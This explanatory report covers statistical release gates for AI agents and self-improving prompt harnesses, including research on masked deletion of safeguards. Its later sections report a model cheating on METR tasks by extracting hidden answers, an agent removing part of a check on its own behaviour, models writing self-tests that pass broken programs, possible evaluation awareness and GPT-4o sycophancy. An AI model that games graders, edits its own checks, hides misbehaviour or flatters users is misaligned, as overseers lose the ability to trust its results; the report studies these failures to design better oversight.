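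One experiment tested the archive's contribution by comparing the full system with one that always built on its most recent version. The full system did better on both benchmarks. This is evidence that being able to return to earlier versions helps, but the comparison system had no gate to stop it from building on a bad change. A greedy gate would at least have kept the best-scoring version, and PACE the best-supported one. The experiment therefore doesn't show that an archive beats a good single-incumbent gate.

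An archive can also work alongside a strict gate. The company can keep the reorganised prompt for engineers to build on while customers continue to use the old one, so rejecting a candidate for release wastes less work. But if the company later picks the best of 80 archived versions, it should test that version on tasks that were not used in the search.

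## Combining the rules and paying for the tests

A company that combines a pass-rate floor, a repeated-trial rule, a zero-failure rule and a no-regression rule gives a good change four chances to fail by bad luck. If a good change has a 95% chance of passing each of ten independent rules, it has about a 60% chance (0.95^10) of passing all ten. With 20 rules, the chance falls to about 36%.

In practice, rules overlap because one botched refund can lower the overall pass rate, the refund score and pass^k at once. This overlap moves the 60% closer to 95%. A company can find its own figure by removing any rule that requires an improvement, running an exact copy of the incumbent through the gate several times, and counting the rejections.

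Extra rules do much less to keep out bad changes. If a candidate leaks bank details but is otherwise sound, the nine rules that don't test for leaks can reject it only by chance. If the leak rule alone would accept this candidate 5% of the time, the full gate would accept it 3% of the time. But the company doesn't have to divide a 5% error allowance among its rules, as it would among many candidates. A candidate that breaks a requirement has to pass the rule for that requirement, so if every rule has a 5% limit on false acceptance, the whole gate does too.

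The calculation is different for rules that accept a change unless a test shows a significant decline. *AgentAssay* tests each scenario this way and blocks a release if any scenario fails. With 50 scenarios and a 5% false-alarm rate in each, this rule would block an unchanged agent 92% of the time. *AgentAssay* therefore applies the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which keeps the chance of any false alarm at 5% by requiring stronger evidence. Here, the clearest decline needs a p-value below 0.1%. The correction also causes more real declines to be missed. With 100 runs of each version, an uncorrected 5% test would detect a drop from 90% to 80% in one scenario about 64% of the time, but the corrected test would detect it only about 14% of the time.

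*AgentAssay* also blocks a release only if the measured drop reaches a set minimum, δ. If the true drop is exactly δ, the measured drop will fall short of δ about half the time, however many runs there are. The paper therefore can't be right to claim that, with enough runs, the test will catch such a drop as reliably as the company likes. A company that wants to catch 10-point drops reliably should set the minimum well below 10 points.

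### Deciding which rules can block a change

The simplest remedy is to let fewer rules block a release. The customer-service company could block on leaks, refund success and the overall pass rate, and make the other seven rules advisory. If a change failed an advisory rule, an engineer would read the transcripts, but the failure wouldn't stop the release. A sound change would then pass 86% of the time. The advisory rules would still raise at least one warning for 30% of sound changes, so an engineer would need time to read those transcripts.

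The company has to choose the blocking rules before the run. If a team may waive any one failed rule after seeing the results, a change that meets every requirement passes the ten-rule gate 91% of the time instead of 60%. But a candidate that breaks one requirement, and has only a 5% chance of passing the rule for it, gets through 65% of the time instead of 3%. The team will nearly always have a plausible reason for the waiver, since the candidate did well on everything else.

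### Holding a change and testing it again

A gate can also return a third verdict, "hold", when the evidence is unclear. *AgentAssay* compares a 95% confidence interval with the threshold. It passes an agent if the whole interval is above the threshold, fails it if the whole interval is below, and otherwise sends the decision to a person. With an 85% threshold and a score of 90%, the lower end of the interval is about 79% after 50 runs, 83% after 100 and just above 85% after 200, so the agent passes only after 200 runs.

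This reflects the uncertainty better than forcing a verdict, but it can produce many holds. After 50 runs, an agent with a true pass rate of 90% would be sent to a person for a decision 89% of the time. If the gate has ten such rules, almost every release will need a manual decision, and the staff will probably start approving releases without much thought.

A hold works better if it leads to more testing under a procedure the company wrote in advance. For example, if a candidate fails a rule, the company could run that rule's test twice more on fresh tasks and admit the candidate only if it passes both times. A sound change with a 95% chance of passing each rule would then have a 99.5% chance, and its chance of passing all ten rules would rise from 60% to 95%. A bad candidate's chance of passing the rule it breaks would rise only from 5% to 5.2%. The extra tests would add about 10% to the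 cost of testing sound changes.

By contrast, re-running a failed gate until it passes makes a bad candidate more likely to be accepted. This table gives the chance that a bad candidate passes at least once if each attempt uses fresh tasks.

| Bad candidate | 1 attempt | 3 attempts | 5 attempts | 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has a 5% chance of passing | 5% | 14% | 23% | 40% |
| 88% agent, 90% floor on 200 tasks | 23% | 54% | 72% | 92% |
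| Leaks on 1% of requests, zero-failure rule on 200 trials | 13% | 35% | 51% | 76% |

Re-running is especially bad for a zero-failure rule, because the failed attempt contained a real leak and a later clean attempt doesn't change that. Teams can also re-run the gate without noticing. Many build systems retry failed tests automatically, and a self-improving agent effectively re-runs the gate when it keeps proposing the same edit in slightly different words.

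Some repeats are legitimate, such as when the test server crashed halfway through. The company should list the acceptable reasons in advance and keep the results of every attempt. If a valid attempt was inconclusive, the company can plan a larger test that counts the earlier results, or use a sequential test that allows repeated looks at the data.

### A worked specification

Song's *Agentic Behavior Engineering* puts most of these rules into one specification. The company starts with a "behaviour contract", which lists numbered rules for one important decision. Song's main example is an agent that decides whether to publish customers' product reviews. Safety rules, and rules for holding back when evidence is missing, need a pass^k rate of 100% over three to five trials, and quality rules need 95%. Song treats the 95% as only a rough guide when there are few cases.

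The tests run in four tiers, from cheap to expensive.

| Tier | What it tests |
|---|---|
| 1 | The ordinary code around the model, using prepared model responses |
| 2 | The candidate on 5–15% of the cases, including every safety case and earlier failures |
| 3 | The candidate on all cases, plus generated variations, long conversations and hostile requests |
| 4 | The candidate against the incumbent on a protected set that developers can't use for tuning |

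Tier 4 uses McNemar's test for pass-or-fail results. For graded scores, it uses the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the sizes of the gains and losses. A company adopting this tier needs to decide whether a candidate must be significantly better or merely not significantly worse. Requiring a significant gain makes sense for an optional prompt edit, but it makes little sense when a provider is retiring the old model and the company just needs a replacement that works as well.

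Song illustrates the gate with invented numbers. An engineer edits the review agent's prompt so that it sends fewer harmless but angry reviews to staff. On 200 cases with five trials each, the overall pass^5 rate rises from 91.0% to 93.5%, but the agent now approves three reviews that contain personal data, so Tier 2 blocks the edit. (The example's counts add up to 95.5%, which makes the average even more misleading.) A second edit gives the privacy rule priority over the agent's judgement of tone. This version has no privacy breaches and moves on to Tier 4.

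The example also shows how easily a company can blur two thresholds. One group of 40 cases combines a 95% rule with a 100% rule, and the final version fails one of the 40. Whether the gate should have blocked that version depends on which rule the failed case tests. Reporting each rule separately would avoid the ambiguity. The final version also passed all 20 privacy cases, but that result can't rule out breaches in up to 14% of similar cases.

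When a candidate fails, Song's method uses software to search for a better version. The search keeps a version only if it takes no prohibited action, does at least as well as the incumbent on every family of scenarios, and does better on at least one. This is another case where a version must pass every rule. Suppose the 200 customer-service tasks form eight families of 25, the incumbent passes 90% of tasks, and a candidate passes 95% in every family, so it fails half as often. In a single run of each version, the candidate's total score would be higher about 96% of the time, but it would match or beat the incumbent in all eight families only 23% of the time. Allowing a slightly lower score in each family would prevent most of these failures.

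Song does not let the search or a self-improving agent change its own scoring criteria, and developers can retire an outdated test only through a separate review.

Song reports no controlled experiment and makes no claim about the cost or speed of the tiers. The only case study with real results uses a short program, with no language model, that allocates electricity demand to data centres. An ordinary version treated a missing record as zero capacity and reported a false shortage of 200 kilowatts, while the version written to the specification reported that evidence was missing. The case study demonstrates a Tier 1 check well, but it has only three test cases and doesn't show that the full method produces better agents.

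### What two gates caught

Maiorano's gate for an internal marketing assistant ran 38 times and rejected only the first two releases, when the assistant cited evidence in just half of the cases that required it. The gate issued "promote" in the other 36 runs and never issued "hold". Those releases may all have been good, or the floors may have been too low to detect a moderate decline.

The safety floor was 95%. The assistant passed between 96% and 98% of safety tests in every run except two short ones, in which it passed them all. Only those two runs would have passed under Song's 100% rule. Maiorano chose the lower floor to allow for borderline requests. A company with the same problem could separate borderline requests from clearly dangerous ones and require 100% only for the dangerous ones.

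Maiorano also had a second language model judge 60 individual answers without seeing the gate's verdicts. The judge rejected nine of the 40 answers that had passed the gate, for faults such as invented features and cut-off text. It accepted 13 of the 20 that had failed, because the gate had failed these for slowness or for using the wrong internal route, neither of which is visible in the text. If the same proportions held across the suite, the average success rate would be about 77%, below the gate's 80% floor, instead of 98%. But the judge's verdicts were far from certain, since it agreed with one human reviewer on only 80% of the answers and with another on only 73%.

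Maiorano (2026), in *LLM Readiness Harness*, tested another gate on software that sorts support tickets. The gate combines task success, policy compliance, cost, speed and other measures into a weighted score, but it also rejects any version that fails on policy compliance, whatever its score. Maiorano deliberately made two damaged versions of the prompt, one without safety instructions and one that biased how the software sorted tickets. The gate rejected both versions on each of two sets of 60 tickets.

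Removing the safety instructions reduced policy compliance from over 90% to zero, which any reasonable gate would catch. The biased prompt was a better test because its effects were mixed. On customer-support tickets, it raised sorting accuracy from 28% to 35% and task success from 27% to 30%, but lowered policy compliance from 97% to 88%. A gate that checked only accuracy and task success would have accepted it.

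On the IT tickets, however, the biased prompt's compliance fell only from 93.3% to 91.5%, or about one ticket. If the tickets were equally hard, an exact copy of the original prompt would score at least one ticket lower about 43% of the time. Maiorano tested no harmless edits, so we can't tell how often this gate rejects good changes. A strict ban on policy violations would reject even the original prompt, whose responses broke policy on two customer-support tickets and four IT tickets.

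The study also compared the original prompt with a revision that was faster and slightly better at sorting IT tickets. With the revision, policy compliance fell from 97% to 89% on customer-support tickets and from 96% to 88% on IT tickets. The biased prompt's compliance fell by about as much on customer-support tickets, where it was rejected. Even the harness's most cautious scoring scheme gives policy a weight of only 25%, so an 8-point drop lowers the total by 2 points, which a gain in speed could offset unless a blocking rule prevented it.

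### What a gate costs

Running 200 tasks five times each on both the incumbent and the candidate takes 2,000 runs. If each run costs 50 cents, half the price in the earlier examples, testing one candidate costs $1,000. A company that tests 100 candidates a year would spend $100,000.

Whether this is worthwhile depends mostly on how many customers the agent serves. With the earlier figures, each point of pass rate is worth 50 cents per request. At 1,000 requests a day, a one-point loss costs $500 a day, so the gate pays for itself if it prevents a loss that would have lasted two days. At 20 requests a day, the same loss would have to last 100 days. Wrongly rejecting a good change also costs money. If the gate rejects a two-point improvement, the company with 1,000 requests a day loses $1,000 for each day it goes without the improvement.

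Running cheap tests first saves money when many candidates are bad. A Tier 2 test on 20 of the 200 tasks, with five trials of the candidate alone, costs $50. If it rejects six candidates in ten, the average cost per candidate falls from $1,000 to $450. The company can also save the incumbent's results and run only the candidate, as *AgentAssay* suggests, which halves the cost of the full test. Re-running the incumbent on a small sample of tasks would help detect any change in the hosted model or server since the saved runs.

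*AgentAssay* claims a larger saving from sequential stopping, which ends a test as soon as the results clearly favour one verdict. It reports 78% fewer trials in experiments with five models and three kinds of job. At that rate, the $1,000 test would cost $220.

The saving depends heavily on the agent. In the paper's worked example, the test must distinguish an agent that passes 90% of runs from one that passes 80%, and a fixed test takes 109 runs. The paper claims savings of 52% if the agent is sound and 69% if it has declined, but its own formulas give about 54 runs in both cases, a saving of about half. The table below applies the same method to other pass rates.

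| True pass rate | Average runs before stopping | Saving compared with 109 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20 | 82% |
| 95% | 29 | 73% |
| 90% | 54 | 50% |
| 85% | 80 | 27% |
| 80% | 54 | 50% |

A 78% saving is therefore plausible for agents that are clearly above or below the threshold, but a company shouldn't budget for it when its agents are close to the threshold. Early stopping also doesn't suit a zero-failure rule, which requires a long run of tests without a failure however well the agent starts.

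*AgentAssay* also advertises savings of up to 100% from analysing recorded runs. Recordings can show whether an agent has used all its tools or broken a rule, but the paper acknowledges that testing a candidate for regressions requires new runs. This weakens its example of cutting a $750 test to $11.10, because 35 of the 50 scenarios in the cheaper version use only recordings. Most of the remaining runs substitute a cheaper model, which helps only if the two models respond similarly to the change.

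Another of its methods summarises each run as a "behavioural fingerprint" of 14 numbers, including which tools the agent used, how many steps it took and what the run cost. The paper reports that this detected 86% of behavioural changes in a setting where pass-or-fail results detected none. But an improved agent also behaves differently from the old one, so it makes more sense to have an engineer investigate a changed fingerprint than to reject the candidate automatically.

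### Checks that call no model

Much of an agent is ordinary code, which a company can test almost for free. In *Layer-Isolated Evaluation*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) describe such tests for an agent that takes restaurant orders. They divided the code around the model into parts that handle tasks such as recognising menu items, calculating prices and deciding when to escalate a request. A suite of 225 checks on these parts ran in 2.39 seconds, while the median live conversation with the agent took 73 seconds.

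These checks give the same result every time, so the company can block a change that fails even one. Adding more checks doesn't create the joint-rejection problem, because a sound change that leaves the tested behaviour alone will pass all of them, even if there are 200. An intended change to that behaviour, such as a new price rule, will fail until someone updates the expected result.

To test the method, Zhang and colleagues deliberately broke seven parts of the code, one at a time. Six faults lowered the overall pass rate by only 1.7 to 5.9 points, but lowered the pass rate on the broken part's own checks by 25 to 91 points. The seventh fault affected how the agent recognised menu items, which many other parts relied on, so the overall rate fell by 26 points. They found a similar pattern with a second restaurant's menu, although they had only 16 checks for it.

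They had written the checks for the same parts they then broke, so large drops were unsurprising. Real faults were harder to catch. When they restored two bugs they had previously fixed, none of the checks failed. In another incident, a change to the order-confirmation code made the agent ignore about half of customers' confirmations. People found the problem by reading conversations, and the suite had no checks for the part of the code responsible. The suite lists that part as "uncovered" instead of giving it a perfect score, so engineers can at least see where tests are missing.

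The checks also compare the code only with its earlier behaviour. If the agent was already charging the wrong price when the company recorded the expected results, the checks will block the correction. Even a correct and complete set of checks would not test how the model interprets an unusual request, so the company still has to pay for live runs before a release. The fast checks are most useful for rejecting broken code before those runs begin.

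## What a passed gate does not show

A gate tests a candidate with the current model and all safeguards working, so a pass doesn't show what would happen if a safeguard failed or the company switched models. The result can also be wrong if the candidate cheats on the tests or controls their scoring.

### Safeguards that overlap

Suppose the customer-service prompt has two rules against revealing bank details to the wrong person. The agent must check the caller's name against the account, and it must send a code to the account holder's phone. Either rule alone stops nearly every leak. If an edit removes the phone code, conversations get shorter, and no new leaks appear in the safety tests because the name check still works. If a later edit removes the name check too, the customer has no protection.

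*Masked Erosion* calls the first deletion "masked" because the remaining safeguard hides its effect. The deletion of the insurer's line about logging would also have been masked if every field in the test data had carried a personal-data tag.

The paper measures what a masked deletion takes away by asking how many more safeguards can fail before harm appears. It counts a harness as protected if the agent does harm in at most 5% of trap tasks, which are tasks designed to tempt it into the harmful action. Then:

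depth = the smallest number of safeguards whose removal pushes harm above 5%

(The paper mostly calls this number the "margin", but that word already means the loss that a no-regression rule tolerates.) With both rules, the customer-service agent has a depth of 2. Deleting one rule lowers the depth to 1 but hardly changes the leak rate, which moves substantially only when the second deletion lowers the depth to 0. Testing the candidate alone can't reveal its depth, because depth depends on how versions with fewer safeguards would behave.

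A somewhat larger safety test doesn't solve the problem. If the harness is still protected after a deletion, the deletion caused new harm in at most 5% of trap tasks, so a batch with four traps has at most a 19% chance of showing any. In the paper's main tests, new harm averaged 1.6%, which gives a batch with four traps about a 6% chance of showing it.

### The experiments

The researchers used two simulated workplaces. In AppWorld, an agent does jobs in everyday apps and keeps notes of login details. In the trap tasks, a note contains another user's working password, which the job doesn't require. Four written safeguards protect that user:

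- each note names its owner
- the agent may use a noted password only if it matches the requester's own
- the agent checks whose account it is in after logging in
- a general rule forbids acting for anyone else

In OpsSim, the agent clears old entries from a computer system, and the trap notes suggest commands that would also delete an entry still in use. One of the four safeguards is an instruction to ask the owner before deleting anything.

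The researchers first measured harm for all 16 combinations of safeguards in each workplace. When the AppWorld agent ran on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash with no safeguards, it misused credentials in 69% of trap tasks. Either naming the owner or matching the password was enough protection alone. The full set of safeguards had a depth of 2.

They then ran 411 improvement loops under ten gate rules. In 393 of the loops, software proposed deleting one randomly chosen safeguard per round, usually for up to eight rounds. The gate compared the harness with and without that safeguard, typically on 40 tasks, about four of which were traps. In the other 18 loops, a language model rewrote the harness freely.

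### Deletions that cost nothing

In AppWorld, the safeguards had little effect on how many ordinary tasks the agent completed, so noise determined most comparisons. The greedy gate accepted 48% of the proposed deletions and left five of six harnesses unprotected, including four with no safeguards. A gate based on McNemar's test accepted 4% and left none of its six unprotected. A simplified version of the *Self-Harness* rule, which compares two halves of the batch, left two of six unprotected.

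The three gates accepted 32 deletions that left the harness protected, and the 114 trap tasks in those batches showed no new harm, so an engineer watching these loops would have had no warning. The greedy gate's final harnesses also solved fewer new ordinary tasks than the original, 35.8% compared with 40.0%.

McNemar's test protected the safeguards mainly by rejecting almost everything. It accepted a real 7.5-point improvement only 8% of the time, compared with 96% for the greedy gate. The test's few mistakes also accumulate over a long run. The researchers project a 19% chance that the harness is unprotected after 64 rounds and a 77% chance after 200.

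### Deletions that make the agent better

A statistically cautious gate works much less well when a safeguard interferes with the task. In one version of OpsSim, the agent had only three steps per ticket, and following the safeguards used up those steps. It solved 30% of ordinary tickets with all four safeguards and 100% with none. The gate based on McNemar's test left 7 of 12 harnesses unprotected, and the greedy gate left 11 of 12.

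The harness did complete more tickets after the deletions, so the result of McNemar's test was not a statistical error. The flaw was in the gate, which counted only completed tickets.

The researchers then varied how much the agent had to give up to use a single safeguard. They gave the agent four steps, which let it use the safeguards without giving anything up, and had the owner fail to reply on some tickets.

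| Ordinary tickets lost to the safeguards | Harnesses left unprotected by McNemar's test |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0 of 6 |
| 3% | 0 of 6 |
| 8% | 1 of 6 |
| 15% | 6 of 6 |
| 32% | 4 of 6 |

More test tasks made this worse. When the safeguard lowered the pass rate on ordinary tasks by 15 points, all six harnesses ended up unprotected with batches of 40 tasks and protected with batches of 20. McNemar's test explains most of this difference. Suppose deleting the safeguard wins 15% of ordinary tasks and loses none, and 90% of tasks are ordinary. The deletion then wins an average of 2.7 tasks out of 20, or 5.4 out of 40. It needs at least five wins to pass the test, so it passes about 12% of the time with 20 tasks and 64% with 40.

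The true difference is probably smaller than none against six, because the researchers' simulation predicted that about two of the six 20-task loops would lose protection. They also tried 120-task batches, which left five of six harnesses unprotected, with losses of only 3 and 8 points. Those batches contained many repeated tasks, and counting each task once would have reversed four of the ten acceptances.

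The company should decide what the safeguard is worth rather than use smaller batches, which miss useful improvements as well as the gain from deleting a safeguard. At 50 cents per point, a 15-point gain is worth $7.50 per request. If a leak costs $50,000, removing the safeguard pays as long as it causes fewer than one leak in about 6,700 requests. A company could reasonably accept that trade, or look for a quicker way to confirm a customer's identity, but if the gate counts only completed requests, the change would pass without anyone considering the trade.

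### Changing the model after acceptance

One AppWorld gate rejected any candidate that did new harm on a trap task in its batch. In one loop, it accepted three deletions in a row, leaving only the rule about matching passwords. The final harness misused credentials in 1 of 40 new trap runs with DeepSeek, but in 23 of 40 (57.5%) with a weaker model, Qwen3-30B.

| Safeguards left | DeepSeek | Qwen3-30B | GPT-6.1 Sol |
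|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Named owner and general rule | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Named owner only | 0% | 22.5% | 7.5% |
| Matching passwords only | 2.5% | 57.5% | 0% |
| None | 47.5% | 60% | 70% |

Either of the two main safeguards was enough for DeepSeek, but Qwen3-30B relied mainly on one of them, the owner's name. Deleting the name therefore removed a safeguard that DeepSeek could do without but Qwen3-30B needed.

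Safety tests with DeepSeek only partly reduced this danger. The next table compares five gates, each with six AppWorld loops. The last column gives the final harnesses' average misuse with Qwen3-30B.

| Gate | Unprotected with DeepSeek | Average depth | Misuse with Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 5 of 6 | 0.33 | 48% |
| Greedy, no new harm in the batch | 1 of 6 | 0.83 | 40% |
| Greedy, with 120 safety runs per version | 0 of 6 | 1.17 | 21% |
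| Greedy, with each safeguard removed in turn | 0 of 6 | 1.33 | 4% |
| McNemar's test | 0 of 6 | 1.83 | 0.4% |

With DeepSeek, the 120 safety runs kept every harness protected, but five of the six ended with a depth of 1. Large safety tests work better when safeguards don't overlap. In a variant of OpsSim where each kind of trap had exactly one safeguard, 120 runs per version exposed every harmful deletion, and the gate kept every safeguard in all six loops.

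Qwen3-30B is a poor stand-in for a model that a company might switch to, because it solved only about 5% of ordinary AppWorld tasks and would fail almost any pass-rate floor. With two stronger models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, harnesses that were still protected under DeepSeek did little harm. Those accepted by the looser gates misused credentials only about 2.5 percentage points more often than those accepted by McNemar's test. The danger is greatest when a company moves some requests to a cheaper model, so the company should rerun its safety tests before doing so.

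An agent can also become less safe while every safety rule stays in place. In three runs of an unmodified version of GEPA, a published tool that improves prompts, every final harness kept the credential rules word for word, but two turned the template for notes into an instruction to log in with the saved details. With DeepSeek, the rules still prevented any misuse. With Qwen3-30B, these two harnesses misused credentials in 2 of 40 runs and 5 of 40 runs, compared with none of 80 for the original. The misuse involved only four different tasks, so it shows how this can happen but gives little idea of how often.

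### Protecting the safeguards

The simplest remedy is to stop the improvement process from editing safety rules. In four of the loops where a language model rewrote the harness, the final harnesses under this restriction solved 72.5% of new ordinary tasks, more than under any other gate, and misused credentials in 1.9% of runs with Qwen3-30B. In the three-step version of OpsSim, locking only the rule about asking the owner kept all six harnesses protected and lowered task success by about 5 points compared with the greedy gate.

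To lock part of a prompt effectively, a company has to know which text matters. One of the four harnesses gained a tip outside the locked section that discouraged "extra profile/account checks". GEPA's new template would also have got past a lock on the credential rules. It is safer to lock every instruction about accounts, passwords and identity, wherever it appears in the prompt.

Another remedy is to test the candidate with each safeguard removed in turn and accept it only if it stays protected every time. This kept all six harnesses protected in both AppWorld and three-step OpsSim. Task success did not fall in AppWorld, but in three-step OpsSim the rule preserved three safeguards that hurt task success, which fell by 35 points. With only 30 trap runs per reduced version, a version with a true harm rate of 10% would pass 18% of the time.

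This method also misses weaker wording. When a language model rewrote the harness, it rarely deleted a safeguard. One rewrite required the agent to check whose account it was in only if the owner was "uncertain or not clearly you". When this check was the only safeguard, harm got through in 38% of trap runs with the original wording and 63% with the new wording. The gate that removed each safeguard in turn accepted weaker versions of the password rule in all three loops where a language model could reword it.

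A limit in ordinary code, such as the refund tool's cap on payments, is even safer because prompt edits and model changes can't remove it.

### Planted deletions and failed predictions

Software planted the deletions in 393 of the 411 loops, so the results show how gates respond to a deletion but not how often a real improvement process would propose one. There is some pressure to delete rules, since accumulated rules may have made one agent worse in the Self-Healing Harness tests. In the loops where a language model wrote the edits, it was told to make the harness cheaper, which also encouraged it to trim checks. The gates accepted ten changes to safety text in those loops, seven of which relaxed a check.

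Many written safeguards may also be unnecessary for a capable model. In a retail customer-service test, DeepSeek asked before all 136 order changes even after researchers removed the rule requiring it to ask. Deleting such a rule does no harm at first, but it could if the company later adopts a model that doesn't ask by default.

Of the 177 predictions the researchers recorded in advance, 113 held, 49 failed, 9 held in part and 6 could not be scored. Only 7 of the 14 predictions behind the main claims fully held. Among the other seven, three effects were smaller than predicted, two were stronger, and two gates that tested for harm protected less than expected. These misses don't reverse the main findings, but they make the exact numbers less trustworthy.

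The researchers had expected deletions in AppWorld to pass because they improved task success. When that improvement did not appear in a second sample, they changed their theory to one based on noise. The greedy gate's poor result fits the new theory well, but it is weaker evidence than if they had predicted it beforehand.

### When the agent games the grader

A passed test proves little if the agent found a way around the task. METR (2026), which tests advanced AI models, encountered this problem in June when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human would need, in hours, for software tasks that the model completes half the time. It counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids.

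GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model that METR had tested with its standard harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, its intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests. METR's estimate of the model's ability depended almost entirely on how METR scored the runs in which it cheated.

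| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it considered none of these figures a robust measurement. Discarding the cheating runs left no results for several informative long tasks. Such tasks were already scarce. According to The Decoder, only five of the suite's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more. In its next update, in November, METR again warned that these abilities were getting harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

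The choice of how to count cheating can also decide whether a system passes an ordinary gate. Suppose the customer-service agent passes 170 of 200 tasks without cheating, fails 10 and cheats on 20. Its pass rate is 85% if cheating counts as failure, 94% if the company discards those tasks and 95% if cheating counts as success. With a 90% floor, the agent fails the gate only if cheating counts as failure.

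Counting cheating as failure is the sensible default when the company wants to know whether an agent can do the job. It is less cautious when the company is testing whether a model is too dangerous to release, because a model that cheats on a task may also have been able to do it honestly. The company should then look at the highest estimate of the model's ability as well as the lowest. In either case, it should decide how to count cheating before the test and report the number of cheating runs separately.

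These rules apply only to cheating that someone detects. Suppose 20 of 100 candidates cheat and the company's monitor catches 15 of them. After the company rejects those 15, the remaining 85 include five that cheat in ways the monitor misses. METR raised a similar worry that if future models show far less misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol, the reason could be that they have learned to avoid detection.

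A model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that observing no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable across settings. It advises reading such results alongside its findings on whether the model knew it was being evaluated.

### Why the proposer must not control the gate

A self-improving agent can most easily game a test that it can change. An agent in *Darwin Gödel Machine* removed part of a check on its own behaviour, and such gaming was more common when agents could see the checking code.

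An agent doesn't have to cheat deliberately for its own tests to mislead it. Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, had language models write programs that play Atari video games. Over ten rounds, each model rewrote both its program and the tests for it. The researchers measured the real game scores separately and never showed them to the model. These were GPT-5.5's results:

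| Game | Random play | Human | GPT-5.5's program | Score on its own tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.7 | 30.5 | 7.4 | 100% |
| Pong | −20.7 | 14.6 | −21.0 | 100% |
| Space Invaders | 148 | 1,669 | 272 | 100% |
| Seaquest | 68 | 42,055 | 0 | 100% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 307 | 6,952 | 879 | 100% |

The program had perfect marks on its own tests for all five games, although it played Pong and Seaquest worse than random button presses would. A model that misunderstands what makes a good player can easily put the same misunderstanding into both the program and the tests. A rule that let the model change its tests only by making them stricter didn't solve this. On Breakout, the rule raised the average real score for only two of the six models tested.

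Guo and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why more careful self-testing may not be enough. Let D be the largest difference between the probabilities that good and bad candidates produce any particular pattern of evidence visible to the agent. For a gate that uses only this evidence,

false-rejection rate + false-acceptance rate ≥ 1 − D

If good and bad candidates look so alike that D is 0.2, the two error rates add up to at least 80%, so at least one is 40% or more. The gate needs evidence that better separates good candidates from bad ones, and tests that overlook the same problems as the candidate are unlikely to provide it.

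The proposed alternative, SEAL, lets the agent keep its own tests for finding bugs but no longer uses them to approve changes. Separate software runs the candidate and the incumbent on hidden games and rejects the candidate if it scores below the incumbent by more than a set allowance. The agent learns only whether the gate accepted the change. After a rejection, the system restores the previous program and tests.

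SEAL raised the average Breakout score for all six models, from 7.4 to 15.2 for GPT-5.5 and from 7.9 to 30.0 for Gemini 3 Flash. Each average comes from only three runs, and in some cases the scores varied enormously between runs. But for all five models that finished in time, SEAL beat a gate that restored old versions the same way but relied on the agent's own tests. This suggests that the outside evidence mattered and that being able to undo a change wasn't enough. When the agent could see the hidden test's scores, the average was lower for five models and unchanged for the sixth.

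For the customer-service company, separation means that the agent can't edit the test tasks, the grader, the thresholds or the software that applies them. The same restrictions should apply to an engineer whose own prompt is being tested.

Outside testers may not be fully independent either. OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on confidential information. METR therefore advises against treating the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

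Even complete separation can't make a gate infallible. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that if proposed programs can be of any kind and can adapt to the gate, no gate that always reaches a verdict can guarantee that it will both reject every useless change and accept every real improvement. This is true even if the gate is hidden from the proposer. A company can still achieve low error rates in practice. If the company limits how long each test runs and how many changes the agent may propose, a gate can check every case and avoid both errors. But that guarantee covers only the score that the gate measures. The gates in *Masked Erosion* were outside the agent's control, yet they accepted the loss of safeguards because their scores didn't include depth.

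## Release decisions at AI companies and under medical-device rules

The gates in research papers usually apply their rules automatically. At AI companies, people decide after seeing the test results, so they can release a change despite a warning or hold back one that scored well. Makers of medical devices in the United States can give up some of that freedom in exchange for permission to update their software without a new review each time.

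### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic in that it flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company's review process did not stop the release.

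The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when tested on its own. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy. OpenAI tested the combined model, but none of its launch tests measured sycophancy.

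The tests OpenAI did run generally had good results. The model did well on standard tests of skills such as mathematics, coding and chat, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI's safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users. The company also measured hallucination and deception, mainly to track progress. Some expert testers gave the main warning, saying the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to choose between their impressions and the positive results, and it launched the update because users had liked it.

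The user trial was a poor check on this update because it measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, and the new training reward used the same kind of ratings. If people tend to approve of flattery, training on their ratings produces a more flattering model, and a trial that counts ratings then records an improvement. The models that wrote their own Atari tests had a similar problem, because the candidate and the test shared a mistake.

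A small trial can also miss rare but serious harm. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If the update had seriously harmed one in 10,000 of them, it would have harmed 50,000 people, but a trial with 1,000 users would probably have included none of them.

OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version of the model on Monday, which took about 24 hours. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* cites a statement by Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI model designer, that the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects. Some of the fault may therefore have been in the prompt rather than the model's weights.

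OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its launch rules and said that hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems could now block a launch, even when the only evidence was indirect or came from testers' impressions. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates before release, and promised to explain the known limitations of small updates as well as large ones.

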